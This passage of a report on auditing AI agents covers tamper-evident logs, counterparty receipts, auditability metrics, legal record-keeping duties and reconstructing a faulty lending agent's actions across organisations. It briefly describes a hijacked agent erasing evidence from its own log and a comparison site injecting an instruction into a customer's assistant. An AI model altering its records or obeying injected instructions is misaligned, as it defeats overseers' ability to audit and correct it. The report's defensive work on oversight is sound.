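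The outside party receives only fingerprints of the events, so it can't tell whether an entry is true or whether one is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder with blockchain copies and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it, but some events may not reach it.

To detect missing and false entries, the bank needs a record from another participant. A *counterparty receipt* is a statement from the receiving organisation, preferably signed, of what it received and when. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes such receipts for agents' actions. In the lending example, the payment firm would return a receipt for every payout order, giving the payee, the amount, the time and its own reference. If a receipt has no matching log entry, the bank probably failed to record a payout. An order that was logged but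 has no receipt probably never arrived or was made up.

Dai and colleagues tested the same principle with a second log outside the harness, which captured the traffic between the harness and the model and the actions on the computer. Using rules fixed in advance, they compared the two logs and caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. On another set of records, in five formats, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations. The model provider's stored copy of each call also matched the second log exactly, so a model host could supply this kind of evidence if it keeps the calls and agrees to share them.

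These were coding tasks in a controlled environment, where one team ran both logs. When the logs belong to different companies, someone first has to match the entries. A receipt also covers only what reached the counterparty. The payment firm can confirm that £250 went to customer-4821, but not that the customer had no credit file. When the lending agent reads the bank's own customer database, there is no counterparty, so the second record has to come from the database or from a gateway that another team runs.

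| Problem | Signed chain | Outside copy of the latest fingerprint | Counterparty receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered middle entry | Detects it | Detects it if the entry predates the copy | Detects it if the counterparty holds the altered detail |
| Event never recorded | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the event reached the counterparty |
| False entry | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the counterparty holds the true detail |
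| Cut-off end | Misses it | Detects it for entries before the last copy | Detects missing events that reached the counterparty |
| History rewritten with a stolen key | Misses it | Detects it for entries before the last copy | Detects changes to details the counterparty holds |

Disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than confirming one. If the bank says it never lends without a credit file, one genuine payout with the code NO_FILE refutes the claim. To support the claim, the bank needs the payment firm's complete list of payouts and the bureau's code for every applicant. If the bureau has lost an hour of its records, Zhao and colleagues would call the claim undecidable for that hour and report the loss as a separate failing.

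### Keeping the agent away from its own log

A hijacked agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of the hijacking. An agent could also destroy records by accident, for instance by deleting old log files when someone asks it to free up disk space. Even if an agent with this access never changes the log, an investigator can't rule out that it did, which weakens the log as evidence.

Many AI agents today have write access to their own records. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents keep a simple text-based log that a malicious tool can overwrite. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes an agent whose transcript is stored in files that its own tools can modify. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. Thirteen kept no suitable record,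 and the other three had only a log that the running software wrote about itself.

Computer security has long relied on separating duties between people and protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. The general security controls of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include both practices. Surapani and colleagues report that NIST's cybersecurity centre now calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

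In the lending example, the bank could run a gateway between the agent and the payment firm. The agent sends its payout order to the gateway, which writes the log entry and then forwards the order. The gateway's account on the log server can add entries but not change or delete them, and neither the agent nor the vendor has an account there. The agent can still explain its decision, and the gateway stores the explanation as the agent's own text. The protection works only if the agent has no other route to the payment firm, so the bank should keep the payment credentials in the gateway.

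### Personal data in a permanent record

Making a log harder to change also makes it harder to remove personal data from it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) explains why the obvious solutions are unsatisfactory. If a bank removes names before writing the entry, an auditor can't tell what it left out. If the bank encrypts them, whoever holds the key can still read them, and the key holder is usually the organisation under audit.

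The bank can put only a fingerprint of the sensitive data in the chain and keep the original in a separate store. It can then delete the original when the law requires it, and the chain still verifies. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which the operator can erase encrypted contents and leave the entries in place.

This is why the example entry contains a fingerprint of the loan application but gives the bureau's code in plain text. If the customer produces a copy of the application, the bank can check whether it is exactly what the agent received. If nobody has kept the original, the bank can't recover its contents from the fingerprint. The bank has to be able to search for the code to find the 100 unsound loans.

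A fingerprint of simple data can reveal the data. If the only unknown is a whole-pound amount from £1 to £500, anyone can compute all 500 fingerprints and see which one matches. The standard defence is to add a long random number to the data before computing the fingerprint, and to store that number with the original data.

### Measuring whether a system is auditable

Nian and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging whether an investigator could reach a defensible conclusion about an agent. Each has two metrics:

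| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions with any record; average share of the necessary fields in those records |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases on record, such as retries and approvals; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a breach until the record can reveal it |
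| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the principal; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | Protection level from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

Suppose a loan takes five relevant actions and the log covers four of them. Coverage is 4/5, or 80%. If two of the four entries contain all the necessary fields and two contain half, average completeness is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 75%. The missing action doesn't reduce average completeness, so the bank needs both figures.

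The protection levels run from none (0) through append-only storage (1) and hash chaining (2) to signatures (3). A score of 3 does little to show whether the log is complete, because a signed chain can miss a lot.

Policy checkability, meaning whether a log contains enough information to show if a rule was followed, is perhaps the most useful idea for an institution. If a bank requires every borrower to have a credit file, but no log entry contains the credit bureau's code, nobody can tell from the log whether the bank followed the rule, however many entries there are. A bank can test its log before anything goes wrong by listing its rules and checking that the log records the fields each one depends on.

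A run counts as auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the institution sets for itself. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what the thresholds should be.

The paper supports its framework with three separate studies. The first ran a scanner on six open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. This is weak evidence about auditability, because a project can have unsafe tools and still keep good records.

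The second study tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, chained record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, which is what an institution most needs when several companies are involved.

The third study tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are gone. The agents' text contained a hidden statistical pattern that indicated which agent had written which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, agent-level attribution reached only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. The method can't restore a missing bureau code or show that a payout followed the rules.

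All three tools come from the same research group, which examined no commercial systems and has not yet fully audited a working agent.

### The cost of logging

Protecting records from alteration takes little computing time, so speed is not a good reason to keep poor records. In Nguyen and Husain's system, adding a signed entry took 23.6 microseconds on average over 5,000 repetitions on one laptop. The system's security checks took about 174 microseconds per request in total, while a call to a language model usually takes seconds. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports a similar speed for a hash-chained log, about 44,600 events a second on a single processor core, or about 22 microseconds per event.

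Aegis's measured delay was much longer because it includes a network request and the policy check. The median was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, and 1% of calls took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. If the lending agent makes ten tool calls for each loan, Aegis adds roughly a tenth of a second per loan.

Storage also grows only modestly. In *Actions with Receipts* (2026), the receipts added 1,876 bytes to each run, and total storage rose by 16.9%.

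These are laboratory figures, and Nguyen and Husain did not measure performance under heavy load. A busy bank also has to decide what happens when the log server fails. If the gateway keeps forwarding orders, 40 payouts a minute go unrecorded. If it waits until the log is back, creditworthy borrowers get their money late, but the bank can account for every payment.

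## What the law requires to be logged and kept

Most record-keeping laws are older than AI agents and apply to particular kinds of business, such as stockbrokers, hospitals or drug factories. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires the AI system itself to produce logs.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's logging rules apply only to systems it classes as *high-risk*. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. AI is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. An agent that drafts a bank's marketing emails falls under neither annex, so the Act does not require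 it to keep logs.

The lending agent decides whether people are creditworthy, which makes it high-risk under Annex III. Its loans are in pounds, but the Act also covers organisations outside the EU when their system's output affects people in the EU. Suppose the bank uses the same agent to lend to customers in the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and helping organisations monitor the systems they use. Settling an individual customer's dispute is not one of the listed purposes, although logs kept for those purposes will often help with it.

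Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for lending, so a vendor could log every crash and version change, leave out the credit bureau's replies, and still argue that it had recorded the relevant events. The replies were relevant after the faulty update because the agent misread them, but the vendor would have had to foresee that when it designed the log.

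### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The Act divides the work between the "provider", which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. Here the agent vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act's "provider" is a narrower term than "outside provider" in general.

The vendor and the bank must both keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The vendor's duty is in Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, and the bank's is in paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is short for a loan, because if the woman whom the agent refused at 10:10 complains eight months later, a company that kept the logs only for the minimum period will no longer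 have them.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the model host keeps the text of each exchange where neither the vendor nor the bank can retrieve it, they do not have to preserve it. Supplying the model does not by itself give the host a duty under Article 19 or 26.

Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that EU financial services law already requires of them, so a bank may have to keep its agent's logs for longer than six months. The bank can also meet the Act's duty to monitor the system by following financial rules on internal governance. The vendor is not a financial institution, so the ordinary six-month minimum still applies to it, and the two sets of logs for one loan could expire years apart.

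A bank can unintentionally take on the vendor's duties. If it buys a general office agent and uses it to judge loan applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must ensure that the system can keep logs. Under the 2026 amendments (official text on EUR-Lex), the original vendor must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system, so a bank that ignored such a clause would have to build the logging without the vendor's help.

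### The timetable after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier. According to EUR-Lex, the EU did this because technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were delayed.

| Systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
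| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL also lists credit scoring among the uses that the rules will cover from December 2027. The lending agent's faulty update took place on 7 October 2026, almost 14 months before Articles 12, 19 and 26 start to apply.

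A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect may stay exempt for longer, because it comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before the rules took effect, so a bank that buys an old product in 2029 could still benefit from the exemption. Agents change often, and the Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change in design. It probably does if the new model handles applications differently, but a vendor has an incentive to call the replacement routine maintenance.

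### A technical standard still in draft

Standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026) is the draft European standard on logging. It contains requirements for choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, storing and protecting the logs, and respecting privacy. Separate parts cover hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications and monitoring after sale.

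The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text describes how to log, while the European one relates this to the Act. If a company follows a European standard formally adopted for this purpose, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement (a *presumption of conformity*).

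Neither standard was final in June 2026. The international one had reached its last draft, and the European one had just been sent to national standards bodies for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, about six months before the rules apply to the lending agent. A vendor that waits for the final text will have little time to rebuild its logs. The draft also applies to every sector, so the bank will probably still have to specify that the log should include the bureau's codes.

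### Trading algorithms in the EU

Under the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), an investment firm that trades by algorithm must keep enough records for its supervisor to check that it follows the rules. A firm that uses high-frequency techniques must also keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled ones, in a prescribed format for five years.

The accompanying technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires firms to record when each material change to trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. That would have been the most useful record of the lending agent's 10:00 update, but the rule doesn't apply to lending, even if the same bank uses similar software on its trading desk. Under the regulation, firms also remain fully responsible for trading software they buy.

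Investigators can put events from several companies in order only if the companies' clocks are synchronised. The EU's 2017 standard allowed high-frequency traders' clocks to differ from Coordinated Universal Time by at most 100 microseconds, and those of most other algorithmic traders by at most one millisecond. A 2025 regulation replaced that standard and extended clock rules to more kinds of firm. Lending has no equivalent rule. The lending agent orders a payout every 1.5 seconds on average, so if the bank's clock and the payment firm's differ by two seconds, an investigator who matches records by time alone may match an order to the wrong payout.

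### US broker-dealers

A *broker-dealer* is a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-3 lists the records it must create, and SEC Rule 17a-4 sets how long it must keep them. The firm must keep its daily record of trades for six years, and order records and business communications for three.

Since 2023, broker-dealers have been able to keep electronic records in either of two ways. They can store them in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or they can keep an audit trail that shows every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, so that they can recreate the original. The second option resembles the chained logs described earlier, although the rule does not require hashes.

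The rules predate customers' AI agents, as the requirements for order records show. The firm must identify the person who entered or accepted the order for the customer, or note that the customer entered it on an electronic system. If a customer's AI assistant places the order using the customer's login, the firm may well record it as entered electronically by the customer.

A firm has to keep an email from the customer's assistant about a trade because it is a communication the firm received. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the thousands of messages its own agent exchanges with its language model. Much of that text may be useless, but it may include the only record of why the agent recommended a share.

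The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, warned in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, and take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and where to involve a person. For generative AI more broadly, it mentioned storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. The report creates no new duties, but a firm that had read it would struggle to convince an examiner that it could not have foreseen these problems.

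### Hospitals and drug factories

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most hospitals, doctors and health insurers. Its security rule requires "audit controls", meaning hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. The rule does not list the fields to record or set a retention period specifically for activity logs. Organisations must keep their security policies, and records of any actions the rule requires them to document, for six years, and some keep their logs that long as a precaution.

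HIPAA covers companies further down the chain than the other rules do. A company that handles patient data for a hospital is a *business associate* and must itself comply with the security rule, as must its subcontractors. If a hospital's agent sends patient notes to a model host, the host therefore needs its own audit controls. The duty doesn't apply when patients give their records to an AI assistant they chose themselves, because the assistant's maker is then working for the patient.

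In drug manufacture, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, change or delete a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. If an agent corrects a temperature reading from 9°C to 5°C in a vaccine batch record, an inspector should be able to see both values and the time of the change. But if the agent uses an employee's account, the audit trail will name the employee.

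Part 11 also covers systems where someone other than the record's owner controls access. On these systems, the manufacturer must protect each record from creation to receipt, using measures such as encryption and digital signatures where appropriate. The FDA has said since 2003 that it will not strictly enforce the audit-trail clause, but it still enforces the underlying manufacturing rules, which require companies to keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires.

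The EU equivalent is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the 2011 version, manufacturers should consider keeping an audit trail based on risk, document the reason for any change to relevant data, and review the trail regularly. A proposed revision, which the Commission published in July 2025, would make the audit trail a firmer requirement, and the trail should record who changed what, when and why. A draft Annex 22 on AI, published with the revision, states that large language models should not be used in critical manufacturing applications. If adopted, it would rule out using an agent like the one in the lending example to help decide whether a batch is fit for sale, however good the agent's logs were.

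### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who must record | What | How long | Who may inspect | Does the duty reach an outside provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Developer and user of a high-risk system | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months; financial institutions keep logs with their financial records | Market surveillance authority, usually the financial supervisor for a bank's regulated services | The developer, yes; a mere model supplier, only through its agreement with the developer |
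| MiFID II and its technical standards | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Orders, cancellations, software changes | Five years for high-frequency orders | National financial supervisor | No; the firm answers for software it buys |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Trades, orders, business communications | Three or six years for the main records | SEC, FINRA and other securities regulators | Yes, if it keeps the firm's required records |
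| HIPAA security rule | Health providers, insurers and their business associates | Activity in systems with electronic health data | No stated period for logs; six years for required documentation | US health department | Yes, including subcontractors that handle the data |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies that keep FDA-required electronic records | Creation, change and deletion of records | As long as the record itself | FDA | Mostly through the manufacturer |
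| EU GMP Annex 11 (2011) | Drug manufacturers | Relevant changes and deletions, with reasons | Batch records: one year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is longer | National medicines inspectors | Through a formal agreement with the manufacturer |

The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose model, tool or service it builds into the system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Only suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. The agreement binds only the agent vendor and the model host, so the bank still needs its own contract with the vendor to see the resulting records.

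If one company makes both the language model and the agent, the EU's AI Office generally supervises that company under the Act. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order the company to keep the data needed to assess compliance. Such an order can preserve logs if it arrives before the company deletes them.

### What falls between the duties in the lending example

Assume that the bank's loans fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules and that those rules already apply. Several events would still have no complete record that a law requires:

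| Event | Closest duty | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The customer tells the assistant to "see what I could borrow" | Probably none that requires a log, because the assistant doesn't decide on the loan | The customer's actual words |
| The vendor updates the agent at 10:00 | Article 12, if the update is a substantial modification or may create a risk | Who approved the update, and how it changed the reading of bureau codes |
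| The bureau replies "no credit file found" | EU consumer credit law, which from November 2026 requires lenders to document the information behind an assessment | How the agent interpreted the reply |
| An employee notices the pattern at 10:25 | Article 26, which requires competent human oversight | What the employee saw, and why nobody noticed earlier |
| The payment firm has 120 payouts in its queue | Anti-money-laundering law, which requires transaction records | Which payouts were still waiting when the bank halted the agent |

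Evidence of human oversight is a common gap. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The bank can usually do this without its vendor's help.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further, arguing that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy the Act where people and AI work together, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, delegation, oversight and attempts at repair. The practical point is convincing. In the lending example, a log could record every tool call correctly and still omit that two employees each thought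 the other was watching the agent. The paper's reading of the law is less certain, because Article 12 does not mention delegation or repair. A vendor could reply that it has to record only events relevant to the three listed purposes.

No duty in the table requires all six companies to use the same reference number for a loan. The companies could each comply fully with their own rules and still leave the bank with records that are hard to match.

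### Logging everything and keeping little

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations process only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, a principle known as *data minimisation*, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. These limits can conflict with an investigator's wish for a complete record kept for years. According to EUR-Lex, data protection law continues to apply to personal data processed under the AI Act, so a bank cannot justify storing everything by citing Article 12 of the Act.

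Agents make the conflict worse because they handle a lot of unstructured text. The lending agent needs a payslip to check someone's income, but the payslip may also show sick pay or trade union fees, which can reveal information that the GDPR specially protects. A log of every message sent to the model would include those details. At 40 loans a minute for ten hours a day, the agent makes 24,000 loans a day. If the lender keeps the full messages for six months, a data breach would expose about 4.4 million borrowers' conversations, or about 44 million if it keeps them for five years.

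The bank can reduce this by setting different periods for different records. It could keep a short entry with the time, software version, bureau code and decision for as long as someone could bring a claim over the loan, and delete the full messages much sooner. But the messages may count as part of the system's automatic log. If they do, the AI Act's six-month minimum normally applies, and a 90-day deletion policy would be too short. When a customer complains, the bank should suspend deletion of that customer's records and ask the other companies to do the same. If the model host deletes its messages after 30 days, a request in the eighth month will be too late.

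Shorter retention makes it harder to find faults that take years to emerge. If an agent slightly underestimates the income of part-time workers, no single decision may look suspicious, and the error may be visible only as a pattern across thousands of old applications. The bank could keep a limited sample for such checks, with names removed where possible. But the sample would help little with an individual complaint, including a request for the reasons behind a decision.

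Access controls protect the data the bank has to keep. A fraud investigator may need one customer's full messages, while an engineer looking for the 10:00 fault needs software versions and bureau codes but no names. The bank can give each a different view of the log and record each time someone opens the full text. This reduces misuse by staff, but the bank still needs a lawful reason to hold the data.

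If the permanent chain holds only a fingerprint of personal data, as described earlier, the bank can delete the original. The GDPR can still apply to the fingerprint, because the bank can link it to a customer for as long as it holds the original or another key to the person's identity. The fingerprint may not be personal data for an outside auditor who receives nothing else. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that whether data stripped of direct identifiers is personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient has reasonable means of identifying the person.

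Customers can also ask a company to erase their data. The GDPR lets the company refuse if EU or member-state law requires it to keep the record, or if it needs the record for a legal claim. SEC rules don't meet the first exception because they are US law, so a US broker-dealer with customers in Europe would need another ground under the GDPR to keep a record that US law forbids it to delete.

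## Joining records from several organisations to reconstruct what happened

Suppose every company in the lending example kept records of its part of the faulty morning and gave them to the bank when asked. The payment firm lists payouts by its own payment numbers, the bureau lists enquiries by report number, and the model host lists calls under the agent vendor's account, with no customer names. Even if each file is accurate, nobody can tell which model call led to which payout.

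Reid and colleagues call this a *broken attribution chain*. To produce a trace, the bank needs something that the separate logs have in common.

Reid and colleagues propose that organisations in a shared environment agree on three things in advance: a way for anyone to check which principal an agent belongs to, a common log they can all verify, and a signature from each participant on its own part of the record. A signature commits the participant to one version of events, which makes it awkward to produce another later, but it does not prove that an action took place. If a bank's partners have not agreed to any of these measures, the bank has to join whatever records it can get.

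### The chance of a complete trace

Five organisations hold most of the evidence about a loan: the bank, the agent vendor, the model host, the bureau and the payment firm. If each of them can supply a usable record of a given loan with probability 0.95, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five can do so is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

About 226 of the 1,000 loans the agent approved after the update would lack at least one record, even if each company were 95% reliable. Each company would need to be about 99% reliable for 95% of the loans to have complete traces.

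Independence is a strong assumption. If all five companies stored their logs with the same cloud service and lost the records of the same loans in one outage, the chance of a complete trace would be 95%. If no two companies lost records of the same loan, it would be 75%. Between 50 and 250 of the 1,000 loans could therefore lack a complete trace, so the bank should find out which companies depend on the same services before it relies on the figure of 226.

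If the failures are independent, at least four of the five records will survive for about 98% of loans, so most incomplete traces will be missing only one record. The bank should therefore plan for a single missing record and work out beforehand which other company could confirm the same facts.

### How a shared identifier travels, and how it gets lost

Records are easiest to join when they contain the same reference number. Trace Context, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2020, defines such a number for web requests. The first system in the chain creates it and attaches it to the request in a header:

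```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90d2b84f36a1c07e4498fb2d13-5f20b9c3e81a7d46-01
```

The first field is the version of the standard. The long second field is the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the chain. The third identifies the sender's step, and each system replaces it before passing the request on. The last field shows whether the sender may have recorded the step. An investigator can search five logs for the trace identifier to collect the entries, then use the step identifiers to work out which step triggered which.

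This depends on everyone passing the header on. Suppose the vendor's software discards it. A system that receives no identifier simply starts a new trace, so the chain looks like this:

| Company | Identifier received | Identifier in its log |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Agent vendor | 7c1e… | None |
| Model host | None | 90d7… (new) |
| Credit bureau | None | a41b… (new) |
| Payment firm | None | e5c2… (new) |

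The loan now has four unrelated identifiers, even though the last three companies followed the standard correctly. A single careless participant in the middle of the chain can cause this.

A company may also drop an identifier deliberately. The standard allows a system at the entrance to a secure network to replace incoming identifiers with new ones, because an outsider could flood it with invented ones. A bank that receives applications from unknown assistants would be sensible to do this. It can still match its records with the sender's if it logs the old identifier next to the new one.

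Engineers mostly use tracing to find slow or broken software, for which a sample is enough. But a bank that keeps one trace in every hundred can expect to have a trace for only one of 100 unsound loans. The trace header is also unsigned, so anyone can copy an identifier into an unrelated request. The bank should therefore confirm any match by checking the amount, payee and time.

Payments are also hard to trace because they often leave the web and continue as bank messages, which lack such a header. ISO 20022, the main international standard for payment messages, has an end-to-end reference field of up to 35 characters that each institution is supposed to pass on unchanged. A trace identifier has 32 characters, so the bank could put it in that field.

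### Reconstructing one £250 loan

After the bank halts the agent that ordered the 10:08:41 payout for a customer with no credit file, the bank's next task is to preserve the evidence. It asks every company in the chain to suspend deletion of records, but its contracts determine whether they have to comply.

The faulty software may be the first evidence to disappear, because the vendor will want to replace version 5.2 as soon as it can. If the vendor keeps no working copy, nobody can reproduce the error. The bank should ask the vendor to save that version, the previous one, and the settings of both. The bank should also record a digital fingerprint (hash) of each file on arrival, so that nobody can later dispute what it received.

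Next the bank matches identifiers. Its log entry for the payout contains the bureau's report number, cb-90417, and the payment firm's reference, pay-66120. Because the bureau and the payment firm issued these numbers, the bank can use them to match its entry to their logs even though the trace identifier was lost.

The entry contains no number that the model host would recognise, so the bank has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the text of the request and the time of the call. If the payment firm had also lost its log, a signed receipt that it issued on the day could replace the log.

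#### Correcting the clocks

Matching by time requires some idea of how far apart the clocks are. A request and its reply provide an estimate. Suppose the two logs contain these times, in seconds after 10:08:

| Event | Bank's clock | Payment firm's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Bank sends the order | 41.0 | |
| Payment firm receives it | | 43.3 |
| Payment firm replies | | 43.5 |
| Bank receives the reply | 41.8 | |

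The payment firm's clock appears to be 2.3 seconds ahead on the outward trip and 1.7 seconds ahead on the return, so the estimate is the average, 2.0 seconds. The messages spent 0.6 seconds in transit altogether (0.8 seconds of waiting minus 0.2 of processing), and the estimate can be wrong by at most half of that, 0.3 seconds. The Network Time Protocol, which keeps computer clocks synchronised, uses the same calculation.

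Correcting for the difference between two organisations' clocks can change who appears to be at fault. Suppose a bank logs that it cut off an agent at 10:25:00.0, and a payment firm logs another order from that agent at 10:25:01.2. If the payment firm's clock is 2.0 seconds ahead of the bank's, give or take 0.3 seconds, the order arrived at 10:24:59.2 on the bank's clock, before the halt. Without the correction, the agent would appear to have carried on after the halt. Clocks drift, so the investigator should repeat the estimate with messages from close to 10:25.

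When the possible times of two events overlap even after correction, their order may still be clear if one depended on the other. For example, a reply cannot precede its request. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport used this principle to build a general method for ordering events. Where no such dependence exists, the accurate entry is "order unknown".

#### Marking the gaps

The bank's trace of the loan might end up like this:

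| Time on the bank's clock | Event | Source | Basis for joining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Customer gives the assistant its instructions | Company behind the assistant | Gap: no answer to the bank's request |
| 10:00 | Vendor installs version 5.2 | Vendor | Version number in the bank's entry |
| 10:08:39 | Application arrives | Bank | token-7731 |
| 10:08:40 | Bureau replies that it holds no file | Bureau and bank | cb-90417 in both logs |
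| About 10:08:40 | Model treats the reply as "no problems found" | Model host | Probable: similar time, matching text |
| 10:08:41 | Agent orders the payout | Bank and payment firm | pay-66120 in both logs |
| 10:11:41 | Money leaves | Payment firm | pay-66120 |

A blank row could mean that nothing happened, that nobody recorded what happened, or that a company has the record and won't share it. The bank should note which of these applies, because it can fill in the row if it later obtains a withheld record. It should also keep "probable" matches separate from certain ones. If the bank fills the gaps to make the account easier to read, a reviewer can't tell which parts rest on evidence.

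### The principal behind an action and the cause of an outcome

Reid and colleagues distinguish *principal attribution*, which means finding who authorised an agent's action, from *causal attribution*, which means finding the agent or step that produced an outcome. The two can lead to different companies. The lending agent paid out on the bank's authority, so the bank is the principal for all 100 unsound loans, even though the vendor's update caused them.

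The path of authority and the path of content can also differ within a single request. When the comparison site hijacked the customer's assistant, the token traced back to the customer, but the instruction came from the site. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend recording the two paths in separate graphs. An investigator with only the authority graph would conclude that the customer had asked for the transfer.

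According to Reid and colleagues, principal attribution fails in three situations: several people share the agent's account, the agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the identity system does not link the agent to an accountable owner. They think mature technology can fix all three within a single organisation.

Causal attribution can fail because the trace has holes, because the decisive step is hard to spot in a complete trace, or because there is no decisive step. Suppose the assistant rounds the customer's income up slightly, the bureau's file is a month old, and the lending agent is a little generous in borderline cases. Each choice is defensible, but together they produce a loan that the customer can't repay. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation* and hold that an investigator can attribute the result only to the participating agents as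 a group. They advise organisations to agree beforehand who is accountable for the system, so that responsibility is settled even if an investigation can't identify a culprit.

### Testing rival explanations

In the trace of the £250 loan, the agent misread the bureau's reply soon after the update. The timing does not prove that the update caused the misreading, because the bureau might have changed its codes that morning or the model host might have switched models. The records can weaken some of these explanations. If the bureau sent the same code for missing files all week, a change in its codes is an unlikely cause. The model version in the log entry dates from September, which makes a switch of models less likely.

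Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished record can never separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. To establish a cause, an investigator should restore the agent to a saved point in the middle of its work, change only the suspected factor, and let it continue. They name four such changes to what the agent has seen:

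- correct an earlier error;
- attribute the same text to a different source;
- replace part of the record with neutral text of the same length;
- insert an error where there was none.

For the loan, the investigator would restore the system to its state when the bureau's reply arrived and run both software versions from there. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so one attempt with each version would prove little. If version 5.1 refused the loan in 20 runs out of 20 and version 5.2 approved it in 19 out of 20, the update would be hard to defend. The runs must use a simulated payment system so that they don't send out another £4,750.

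Restoring the exact state is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored it. Some tool calls in the environment failed at random, as they do in real systems. With a 5% failure rate, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and with a 20% rate it differed in 20. Yet the snapshots had identical fingerprints, and five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed with one another.

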